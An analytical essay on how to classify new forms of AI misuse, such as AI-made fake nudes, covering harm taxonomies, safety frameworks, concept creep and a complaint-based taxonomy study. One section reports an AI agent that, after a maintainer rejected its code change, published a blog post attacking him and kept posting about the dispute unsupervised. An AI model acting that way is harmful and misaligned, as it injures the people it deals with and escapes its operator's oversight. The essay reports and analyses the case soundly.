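AI-made abuse imagery is nonetheless increasing. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, examine and classify suspected images. They found more AI-made ones in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). That count depends on how hard the analysts search, but it is much closer to what newspaper readers thought the CyberTipline figure measured.

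NCMEC's "nexus" category includes both a boy's fake nude of a classmate and an old photograph that Amazon found in a dataset, because both involve AI. The fake nude needs a response from a school, a detective and perhaps a counselor, while the photograph needs Amazon to delete the file and tell someone where it came from.

### The classmate in three taxonomies

Researchers make similar choices when they build a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories that people use to write policies, train filters, test models or count incidents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 existing AI risk taxonomies and proposes another. These taxonomies organize risks in different ways. For example, IBM's follows the stages of building a system, while a Chinese government framework sorts risks by source.

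AILuminate is a widely used safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its first full version, from December 2024, grades chatbots' written answers on 12 hazards. Two newer lists come from academic researchers. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merges categories from AILuminate, government standards and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic into 15 categories with 57 subcategories. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes HARM66+, a list of 66 types of harm whose classification starts with who or what is harmed.

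| Taxonomy | The fake nude of a fifteen-year-old classmate | The same picture if she is nineteen |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Child sexual exploitation | Probably sex-related crimes, or privacy |
| HarmProfile | Sexual content, as CSAM | Sexual content, as non-consensual material |
| HARM66+ | Public shaming, loss of social privacy or harm to mental health | The same |

Age makes no difference in HARM66+, because its types describe what happened to the victim, not the offence. The list has no entry for sexual abuse. Someone who used it to count incidents would record fake nudes under shaming or lost privacy, and couldn't separate them from leaked diaries.

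Khan and Prithula designed their categories to be mutually exclusive, but the classmate's case fits at least three of them. They checked the list by removing each category in turn and asking whether some harms could no longer be expressed. This test can show that a category is needed, but not that two people would put the same incident in the same category.

Grouping also affects what researchers measure. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues tested 23 models on one subcategory from each of the 15 categories. Their "Sexual Content" category contains CSAM, grooming, non-consensual material and adult erotica, so a model's result on one of these represented all four. They did test nine of the models on all 57 subcategories. Each model's scores also varied a good deal between categories. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 0.91 out of 1 for harmfulness on financial scams but 0.47 on dehumanizing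 language, a difference that a single average would hide.

There is little evidence on whether labellers agree. Ma and colleagues scored how harmful each answer was with an automated grader, and also had another model pick the worse of two answers. The two methods correlated only moderately, at 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. This result concerns severity. The study couldn't test agreement about categories because the models had to write each example to fit a label chosen in advance. Meta's specialists and the Oversight Board carefully studied the same eight seconds of video and reached opposite conclusions, so moderators with a minute for each post probably disagree fairly often.

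The category can affect how severe a problem is judged to be, even when everyone agrees on how often it occurs. Galdon Clavell and colleagues audit models for leaks of personal data and grade the severity from 0 to 5. For information that a user typed in earlier, a model gets the worst grade if it leaks the data in at least 60% of trials. The threshold is only 30% for information memorized in training, because the person concerned does not know that the model holds it. A leak rate of 45% therefore gets the worst grade for memorized information but a milder one for information a user typed in.

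### Risks that can delay a release

A few kinds of misuse get much more scrutiny than a usage policy provides. Large developers also publish safety frameworks for risks they consider severe enough to delay or stop a model's release. The company tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. If the model crosses the threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it. A usage policy mostly applies to people who already have access to the model.

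OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and limited the framework to severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk also had to be measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

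There is a reasonable case for this decision. A laboratory test of how convincing an essay is reveals little about whether a model could swing an election. A company can also usually respond to propaganda while it spreads, but not to a released virus. And the old category hadn't stopped anything. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk for persuasion, and its rules allowed it to release medium-risk models.

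Investigations start only after someone has begun misusing a model, and they cover only the company's own service. Some of the banned accounts in OpenAI's February 2026 report were involved in a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister, and OpenAI could act against them only after noticing them. A published threshold, by contrast, gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to before a release. Although OpenAI dropped a test for persuasion, its current usage policy still forbids election interference and efforts to discourage voting.

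The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must assess all four risks before they put one of their most capable models on the market. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, send the EU's AI Office a report, and tell it about serious incidents.

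OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it took on a version of the persuasion category it had dropped three months earlier. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still binds both companies.

Scams, harassment and fake nudes remain in the lower tier almost everywhere. The manipulation category is limited to targets such as large populations or heads of state, so it doesn't cover a romance scam against one widow. The code doesn't include fake nudes among the four risks that every signatory must assess, though signatories must also look for other systemic risks and could include them there. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would probably exclude them too, since it is based on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. Companies generally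 don't have to show a regulator before release how easily their models can be made to help with misuse in this tier.

The EU's new ban on nudify tools is an exception. It requires technical protection, so fake nudes get some of the scrutiny before release that the frameworks reserve for catastrophes, even without being classified as one.

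## How new AI misuse should be classified

Schools, courts, platforms and AI companies have variously classified fake nudes as bullying, privacy violations, copyright infringement and sexual abuse. Much of the disagreement comes from using different criteria. A policy writer can classify a new kind of misuse by its content, what the offender did, the harm to the victim, or which institution can act.

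### Four ways to sort

Classifying by content means looking only at the picture, recording or text. A moderator can do this quickly without knowing who made the item or why, and software can do much of it for millions of items. It works best for material that nobody should have, such as known images of child abuse, but most material isn't like that. A nude that a woman sold to her subscribers and a copy that her ex-boyfriend stole can be identical files, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its being shared. Meta had this difficulty with the eight-second Instagram video. In the United States, laws that single out content also face the strictest constitutional tests.

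Classifying by conduct means asking what somebody did, and with what knowledge and purpose. This is the fairest basis for punishment, because people can know in advance what they mustn't do, and because it separates a boy who forwards one picture from a boy who runs a campaign. It also still works when the technology changes. Lying to a woman to get her money is fraud whether the lie comes by letter or in a cloned voice. But what an injured person needs doesn't depend on the offender's purpose. England's 2015 offence left out people who shared a picture for a laugh, though the woman in it was no better off. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without asking a person to approve each step, can also make it unclear whose conduct is at issue.

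Classifying by harm starts from what happened to the victim and leads most directly to a remedy. Someone who lost money needs a refund, and someone shown in a fake nude needs it taken down, whatever method the offender used. A category built on harm also covers methods not yet invented, which was part of McGlynn and Rackley's case for "image-based sexual abuse". The main objection is that harm varies with the person harmed, so the person acting can't always tell beforehand whether he is breaking a rule. Harm also isn't always a wrong. A mayor humiliated by an accurate news report has suffered, but she has no claim against the reporter. Albany County's cyberbullying law failed largely because almost any unwelcome message can annoy or humiliate somebody.

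The remaining option is to ask who can do something about the problem and choose the category that brings them in. A right is of little use if nobody enforces it. If a woman's picture is spreading on a site that responds only to copyright notices, she should send one, even if another category describes the harm more accurately. But an institution that can act may not be fit to judge. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, describes a dispute over spam in which each party could act against another with no duty to hear its side first. In late 1998 a private blacklist called ORBS decided that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had bad email practices, because MIT didn't automatically block outsiders from relaying mail through its servers. Subscribers to the list, including Hewlett-Packard, began rejecting mail from MIT, which had received no notice. MIT's network administrator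 planned to reject Hewlett-Packard's mail in return. Then ORBS's own internet provider cut ORBS off for breaking its rules.

This approach also gives a legislator little guidance, since she can change which institutions are able to act.

The four approaches conflict mainly when people expect one of them to answer every question. Content is enough to justify hiding a picture for two days while somebody investigates. The offender's conduct should determine the punishment, the harm should determine what the victim receives, and the powers of the available institutions should determine whom she contacts first. English law on intimate images already works partly this way, because the offender's motive affects his sentence and registration as a sex offender but not the victim's anonymity.

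### Several labels at once

If different decisions need different tests, one incident will often need more than one category. The argument for using several categories depends on a few premises, some stronger than others.

One act can wrong several people, or one person in several ways. The robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice wronged Biden, the voters it misled, and the former party chair whose phone number it displayed.

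The argument also requires that one category's remedies can't replace another's. This is usually true, since a teenager who has paid a blackmailer needs help from both his bank and a counselor. But some labels bring no remedy. Curl's maintainers could call worthless bug reports "spam", but the label gave them no new way to deal with the reports. An extra label should therefore add a remedy or duty, or allow a count that somebody needs.

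It is less certain that institutions can work on the same case at the same time. Detectives sometimes ask a principal to stop interviewing pupils, and a platform that deletes a fake immediately may destroy evidence unless it keeps a copy. Staff may also apply multiple labels inconsistently. One New Jersey superintendent reportedly agreed that two labels fitted a case but told the school to drop one.

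Critics can object that institutions that share responsibility will each leave the problem to the others. If Lancaster Country Day School's account is right, two institutions knew about the fake nudes there and the pictures kept coming for months. A third institution might have helped, or it might have given everyone another reason to assume that somebody else was dealing with the problem. The best answer is to put one institution in the lead and make it check that the others have acted.

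Double punishment is a more serious problem. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy stops an American state from prosecuting someone twice for the same offence, but a school suspension isn't a prosecution. Under a test from *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), courts also generally treat two crimes as different if each requires proof of something the other doesn't. A Pennsylvania court could therefore probably convict the thief who imitates a grandson of both theft and digital forgery, since one requires taking property and the other requires an AI-made likeness. Two convictions may be fair if the grandson counts as a second victim, but otherwise they punish the thief twice for one phone call. Victims should get the remedies that come with every label, but only one label should set the punishment unless the act wronged somebody else too.

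More labels also give officials more discretion, so similar cases may end differently, as they did for the three groups of boys in Pennsylvania. Requiring a single label wouldn't remove that discretion. New Jersey administrators had one main category for bullying and still used their own informal tests to decide who belonged in it. Asking officials to write down why they chose a category would improve consistency more, although the confidentiality of juvenile cases limits how much outsiders could check.

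### Old categories and new ones

Sometimes no existing category fits a new misuse well enough to be the main one. Lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether to stretch an old category or write a new one. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, federal appeals judge Easterbrook (1996) made the classic argument for keeping the old ones. A course on the law of the horse would collect cases on people who sell horses, race them, treat them or get kicked by them, but it would miss the general principles of contract and injury law that explain those cases. Easterbrook thought "cyberspace" was the same kind of subject, and he advised lawyers to develop sound general rules and apply them to computer networks. He argued that the law had not yet adapted even to the photocopier, and that lawyers' predictions about technology, including his own, were likely to be wrong.

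On this view, "AI misuse" is no more a kind of wrong than "horse misuse". That is convincing for the bail call, which fraud law already describes accurately. But Easterbrook supported some new rules. He wanted property rights in internet domain names, for example. He also wanted lawmakers to assign new rights in a way that was easy to reverse, because he expected people to correct any mistakes by bargaining with each other. Bargaining could work for publishers and readers, but a girl can't bargain with strangers who have a fake nude of her.

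Lessig replied that the internet could teach lawyers something general. He argued that four things regulate behavior: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online is software code. A rule against selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. The same rule failed online in the 1990s because website operators couldn't see who was visiting. The rule depended on a fact about the physical world that few people had needed to think about.

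Older rules on sexual images also depended on a fact of this kind. Legislators could reasonably leave out convincing fakes while making one took skill and time. Nudify apps removed that obstacle, and a government following Lessig's scheme would look for ways to put one back. It can do this through code, by requiring image generators to have safeguards, or through the market, by cutting off payments to the apps. Lessig also warned that people rarely notice when software carries out somebody's policy. If a chat room admits only 23 people, users may assume the limit is technically necessary. Similarly, a user may not know whether a chatbot's refusal comes from a law, a company rule or a filtering error.

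*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) takes a more practical approach to the dispute by splitting it into three questions: whether existing law applies, whether applying it would serve the law's purpose, and who should decide. For example, a speed limit may well apply to a driverless car. The limit still makes sense if its purpose was to save fuel, but it may no longer make sense if its purpose was to allow for slow human reactions. Similarly, copyright law may apply to a nudified selfie, but it was written to protect authors' rights in their work, not anyone's dignity, and a platform's copyright team seems poorly suited to decide a case of sexual abuse.

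In a classroom example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a country has one law for houses and another for boats, and somebody invents the houseboat. A lawyer can call the result an overlap, because both laws seem to cover it, or a gap, because neither lawmaker had it in mind. Calling it an overlap favors clarifying the old laws, while calling it a gap favors writing a new one. People who say there is a "legal gap" for some AI misuse have therefore already started to argue for new legislation.

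Stretching an old rule to cover a new technology can go badly wrong. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, requiring them to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before attacking it. But a submarine has no room for those people and can't safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, yet it still formally binds the countries that agreed to it. Crootof and Ard cite trespass claims over spam as another poor fit, because courts extended the same theory to noncommercial email and to useful programs that collect information from websites. They recommend that anyone who relies on an analogy explain it and re-examine it before stretching it further.

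Waiting also has a drawback. Crootof and Ard point out that a permissive approach leaves the people a technology harms to campaign for a rule, while a precautionary one leaves the campaigning to the people who profit from it. Victims of fake nudes would find it hard to campaign because they are scattered and often young, and many would prefer not to be known as victims.

A reasonable test is whether using the old category requires pretending that the misuse is something it isn't. Prosecutors in the Lori Drew case had to treat a cruel hoax as hacking, but the bail call is plainly fraud. Where the old category nearly fits, it is often better to amend one of its elements than to create a new category. England did this by extending its intimate image offences to pictures that merely appear to show someone. The Stanford proposal to define fake nudes as cyberbullying would similarly let schools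 use policies they already have. A wholly new category starts without precedents or experienced staff, and if it names a technology, it may not cover a human mimic who does the same thing.

### When a category grows too wide

Widening a category repeatedly can make it less useful. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, called this process "concept creep" in a 2016 article of that name. He argued that psychologists had expanded the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice in two directions. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of case, such as bullying by phone message, while vertical creep extends it to milder cases, such as bullying that happens only once. Haslam accepted that these changes were often well motivated, but he worried that they could lead people to treat ordinary experience as illness and encourage "virtuous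 but impotent victimhood".

Extending "sexual abuse" from a stolen nude to a convincing fake is mostly horizontal creep. Extending it to an edited picture of a woman in a bikini is partly vertical, and extending it to a chatbot's crude joke about her looks would be more so. Vertical creep is the bigger worry for law and company policy, because penalties and reporting duties that legislators designed for serious cases then apply to milder ones.

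Mina Cikara countered in *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment* (2016) that a wider concept can help people whose injuries had no recognized name and who had been easy to ignore. Jane, whose ex-boyfriend posted her pictures only once, needed this kind of expansion. Some apparent vertical creep also adapts a definition to new technology. Olweus's requirement that bullying be repeated, for instance, suits a playground better than the internet.

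Some experimental evidence supports Haslam. In *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (2023), Brodie Dakin, Haslam and colleagues found that people took a harm concept less seriously after seeing milder examples of it. If this carries over to courts and moderation teams, which the experiments didn't test, victims of the worst abuse benefit from keeping the category narrow.

Categories can also widen without anyone deciding that they should. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series that ran from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple ones blue. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. A moderation team that reduces severe harassment may likewise begin to count milder remarks as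 harassment, and then report that harassment hasn't fallen.

A legislature can extend removal and support to milder cases while keeping the heaviest penalties for the cases the law was first written for. This would address much of Haslam's concern without denying help to people like Jane.

### Revising a taxonomy from evidence

Someone still has to notice when a list of harms no longer matches what people experience. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to build a list from complaints instead of expert opinion. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 Reddit forums. An AI model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI.

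The model summarized each post and reduced it to short concepts, such as "API token leaks". It then merged similar concepts, 200 at a time, until about 43,000 remained. The researchers asked it to arrange the 20,000 most common concepts in two levels, which produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The model then assigned the posts to these, giving a post several labels where more than one fitted. The computing cost about $3,500, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat this every few months.

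Rowe and colleagues compared their list with an expert list, the MIT AI Risk Repository. Their list fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 entries, partly covered eight, and missed environmental harm, concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It also had entries that the repository lacked, including pay algorithms that gig workers consider unfair, employers who adopt AI too early, and grief at losing an AI companion. About 8,500 posts were about this grief. They surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Experts who revise a list every few years would have noticed this grief much later.

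The method makes many errors. To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Fifteen of the kept posts weren't about harm from AI. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 don't belong in the data, though the later sorting may have set some aside. The model had wrongly rejected only one post, so the study reports that it found 97% of the relevant ones. But the full collection contains about nine rejected posts for every kept post. If the model wrongly rejected one in 50 of those too, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80%. This estimate rests on a single error, but the true figure is probably below 97%.

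The researchers found that 89% of the labels they checked were right. They checked only labels the model had assigned, so the figure doesn't show how many labels the model missed. The two researchers agreed only 72% of the time before they discussed their differences. Institutions that use several labels at once should expect similar disagreement among their staff.

Using Reddit posts as the source causes a different problem. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A girl who doesn't know that a fake nude of her exists won't post about it. The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, the largest category, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how serious a harm is. The list also puts deepfake nudes under misleading content, next to political disinformation,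 so someone who used it to assign remedies might respond to a fake nude with fact-checking.

Rowe and colleagues call their taxonomy a scouting tool. A sudden rise in one kind of complaint is a good reason to review a policy early, but people still have to decide whether the complaints describe a wrong, who committed it, and how to respond.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun sent the project a small change meant to make its code run faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account belonged to an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun, which replied with a link to a blog post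 attacking him (Willison, 2026). 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and of having "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he had given the agent its own accounts, switched it between several AI models, and wanted to see whether it could contribute to open-source projects. The article also reports that he apologized and said he had neither commissioned the attack nor read it before publication. Because he is anonymous, outsiders can't easily check his account. Shambaugh, quoted by Slashdot, puts the chance that a human was posing as the agent at 5%.

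Shambaugh called the post defamation and harassment. Defamation is a poor fit for the passage that 404 Media quotes, because its basic facts were roughly right (the project had reserved the task for people) and "gatekeeping" is an opinion. Other parts of the post may have been easier to prove false.

Harassment is a closer fit, but it often requires intent or repetition. A court can't convict an AI agent, and the operator denies knowing about the post. By his own account, he gave a program the power to publish about real people and left it unattended, and few rules have a category for that.

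Shambaugh thinks that exactly how autonomous the agent was matters to safety researchers but doesn't change what the case means for everyone else. He is right about the remedy, because a category that applied only to autonomous agents would depend on the least certain fact in the case, and the injury to him is much the same whoever wrote the post. A person who found the post could ask him about it, but he also worried about what another AI agent would make of it, in a passage quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2026).

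The agent kept posting about the dispute, according to jmason.ie, so targeted harassment is a defensible lead category if the first remedy is to stop the agent and review the posts, not to punish somebody. Most people would call a single angry post about a rejected change rude if a human had written it, and calling it harassment merely because software wrote it would stretch the term. Failure to supervise an agent should be a secondary category, so that the operator is responsible for what his account publishes whether or not he wrote it. The record should list AI as the method. GitHub and the blog's host could act on either category. The companies whose models he used were less able to act, since each may have seen only part of what the agent did.

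The news site Ars Technica also published an article about the affair with quotes Shambaugh had never given, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the writers had used a chatbot that couldn't open his blog and made up plausible quotes instead. The wrong here was a newsroom's failure to check its facts, which an identifiable publisher could put right by withdrawing the article, as it did. Classifying by content alone would hide this difference by grouping the article with the agent's post, as AI-generated text that misrepresented the same man.

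### A companion modelled on an acquaintance

A harder, hypothetical case involves no publication. A man gives an AI companion app a colleague's name, photographs from her public profile and a few voice messages she once sent him. The companion sounds like her, flirts with him and agrees to whatever he suggests. He shows it to nobody, but she finds out when a message from it appears on his phone during a meeting, next to a picture of her face.

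The colleague has agreed to nothing, but a moderator who read the conversations would see a willing partner and no sign of coercion, because the software generates the agreement. The rules on intimate images may apply if the app also makes nude pictures of her, but most of them don't cover affectionate text and speech.

The man's conduct is also hard to fit into the usual categories. He hasn't deceived or threatened anyone, and he had communicated nothing to her until the message appeared. But she has lost control over a sexual use of her identity and may find it very hard to keep working with him. Before she found out, she had what Felstiner and colleagues called an unperceived injurious experience.

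The best argument for leaving the man alone is that people are free to imagine what they like about each other. A private story about a colleague may be creepy, but few people would want the police to look for it. The AI companion differs because a company holds her face and voice and uses them to simulate her, and because the result can leak. These are reasons to protect her data, but they are weaker reasons to conclude that he has sexually abused her.

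Unauthorized use of her likeness is therefore the better lead category as long as he keeps the companion private. The remedy would be to delete the companion and her photographs and recordings, and to stop him from building another. Sexual abuse should become the lead category if he makes explicit images or recordings of her, or shows others a sexualized version of her. Stalking should also apply if he uses the companion to monitor or pursue her. McGlynn and Rackley might object that "likeness" hides the sexual side of what he did. A company could partly meet that objection by naming sexual impersonation in its own rules, which need not carry a criminal penalty.

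The company also has to decide whether the person shown must complain or the user must first show that she consented. A policy that relies on her complaint will almost never protect her, because she can't see the companion. Meta's Oversight Board treated AI-generated sexual impersonations as non-consensual by default, and an app could do the same by asking users to show that a real person has agreed before it imitates her romantically. Complaints on social media would be a poor guide. If the company deleted the companion, the man might post about his grief, and a study like Rowe et al.'s could count him as a victim but miss the colleague.

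### A procedure for policy writers

The following procedure is the author's own synthesis of these arguments, and no institution has tested it.

1. Describe the act without naming a category. Write down who did what to whom, with what tool, and which facts are still uncertain. For the Shambaugh case, the title of the incident linked to AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) comes close, with an agent that "allegedly" published a "personalized accusatory blog post".
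2. List the victims and remedies. Include people who may not yet know about the act, and note which remedies are urgent.
3. Assign a lead category and any secondary ones. The lead should bring the most urgent remedy without forcing anyone to misdescribe what happened. Add a secondary category only if it brings another remedy or duty, or a count that somebody needs.
4. Name who acts. Give each category an office with the power and staff to use it, and make the lead office confirm that the others have responded.
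5. Set a review date. Bring it forward if cases pile up under "other", complaints surge or a court changes the law. At the review, ask staff to classify some old cases again without seeing the earlier answers, to find out whether their standards have drifted.

Classifying a new kind of misuse takes time. A large company can do it once for each kind and then train its moderators on the result, but a school with one overworked counselor will need somebody else to do it. In urgent cases, a platform should be able to hide a picture first and classify it afterwards.

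Naming who acts is hard because a policy writer at an AI company can't give orders to a school or a police force. She can only ask in advance whether they will take such cases, and some will refuse. Reviews also make categories less stable, so users find it harder to know the rules. Researchers can't compare one year's figures with the next unless somebody keeps counting under the old definitions for a while.

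Each secondary category reduces a victim's privacy, because another office learns her name and may see the picture. She may have wanted only to get the picture removed. Unless the law requires a report, she should be able to refuse the other referrals, even if some offenders then escape punishment and official counts are too low.
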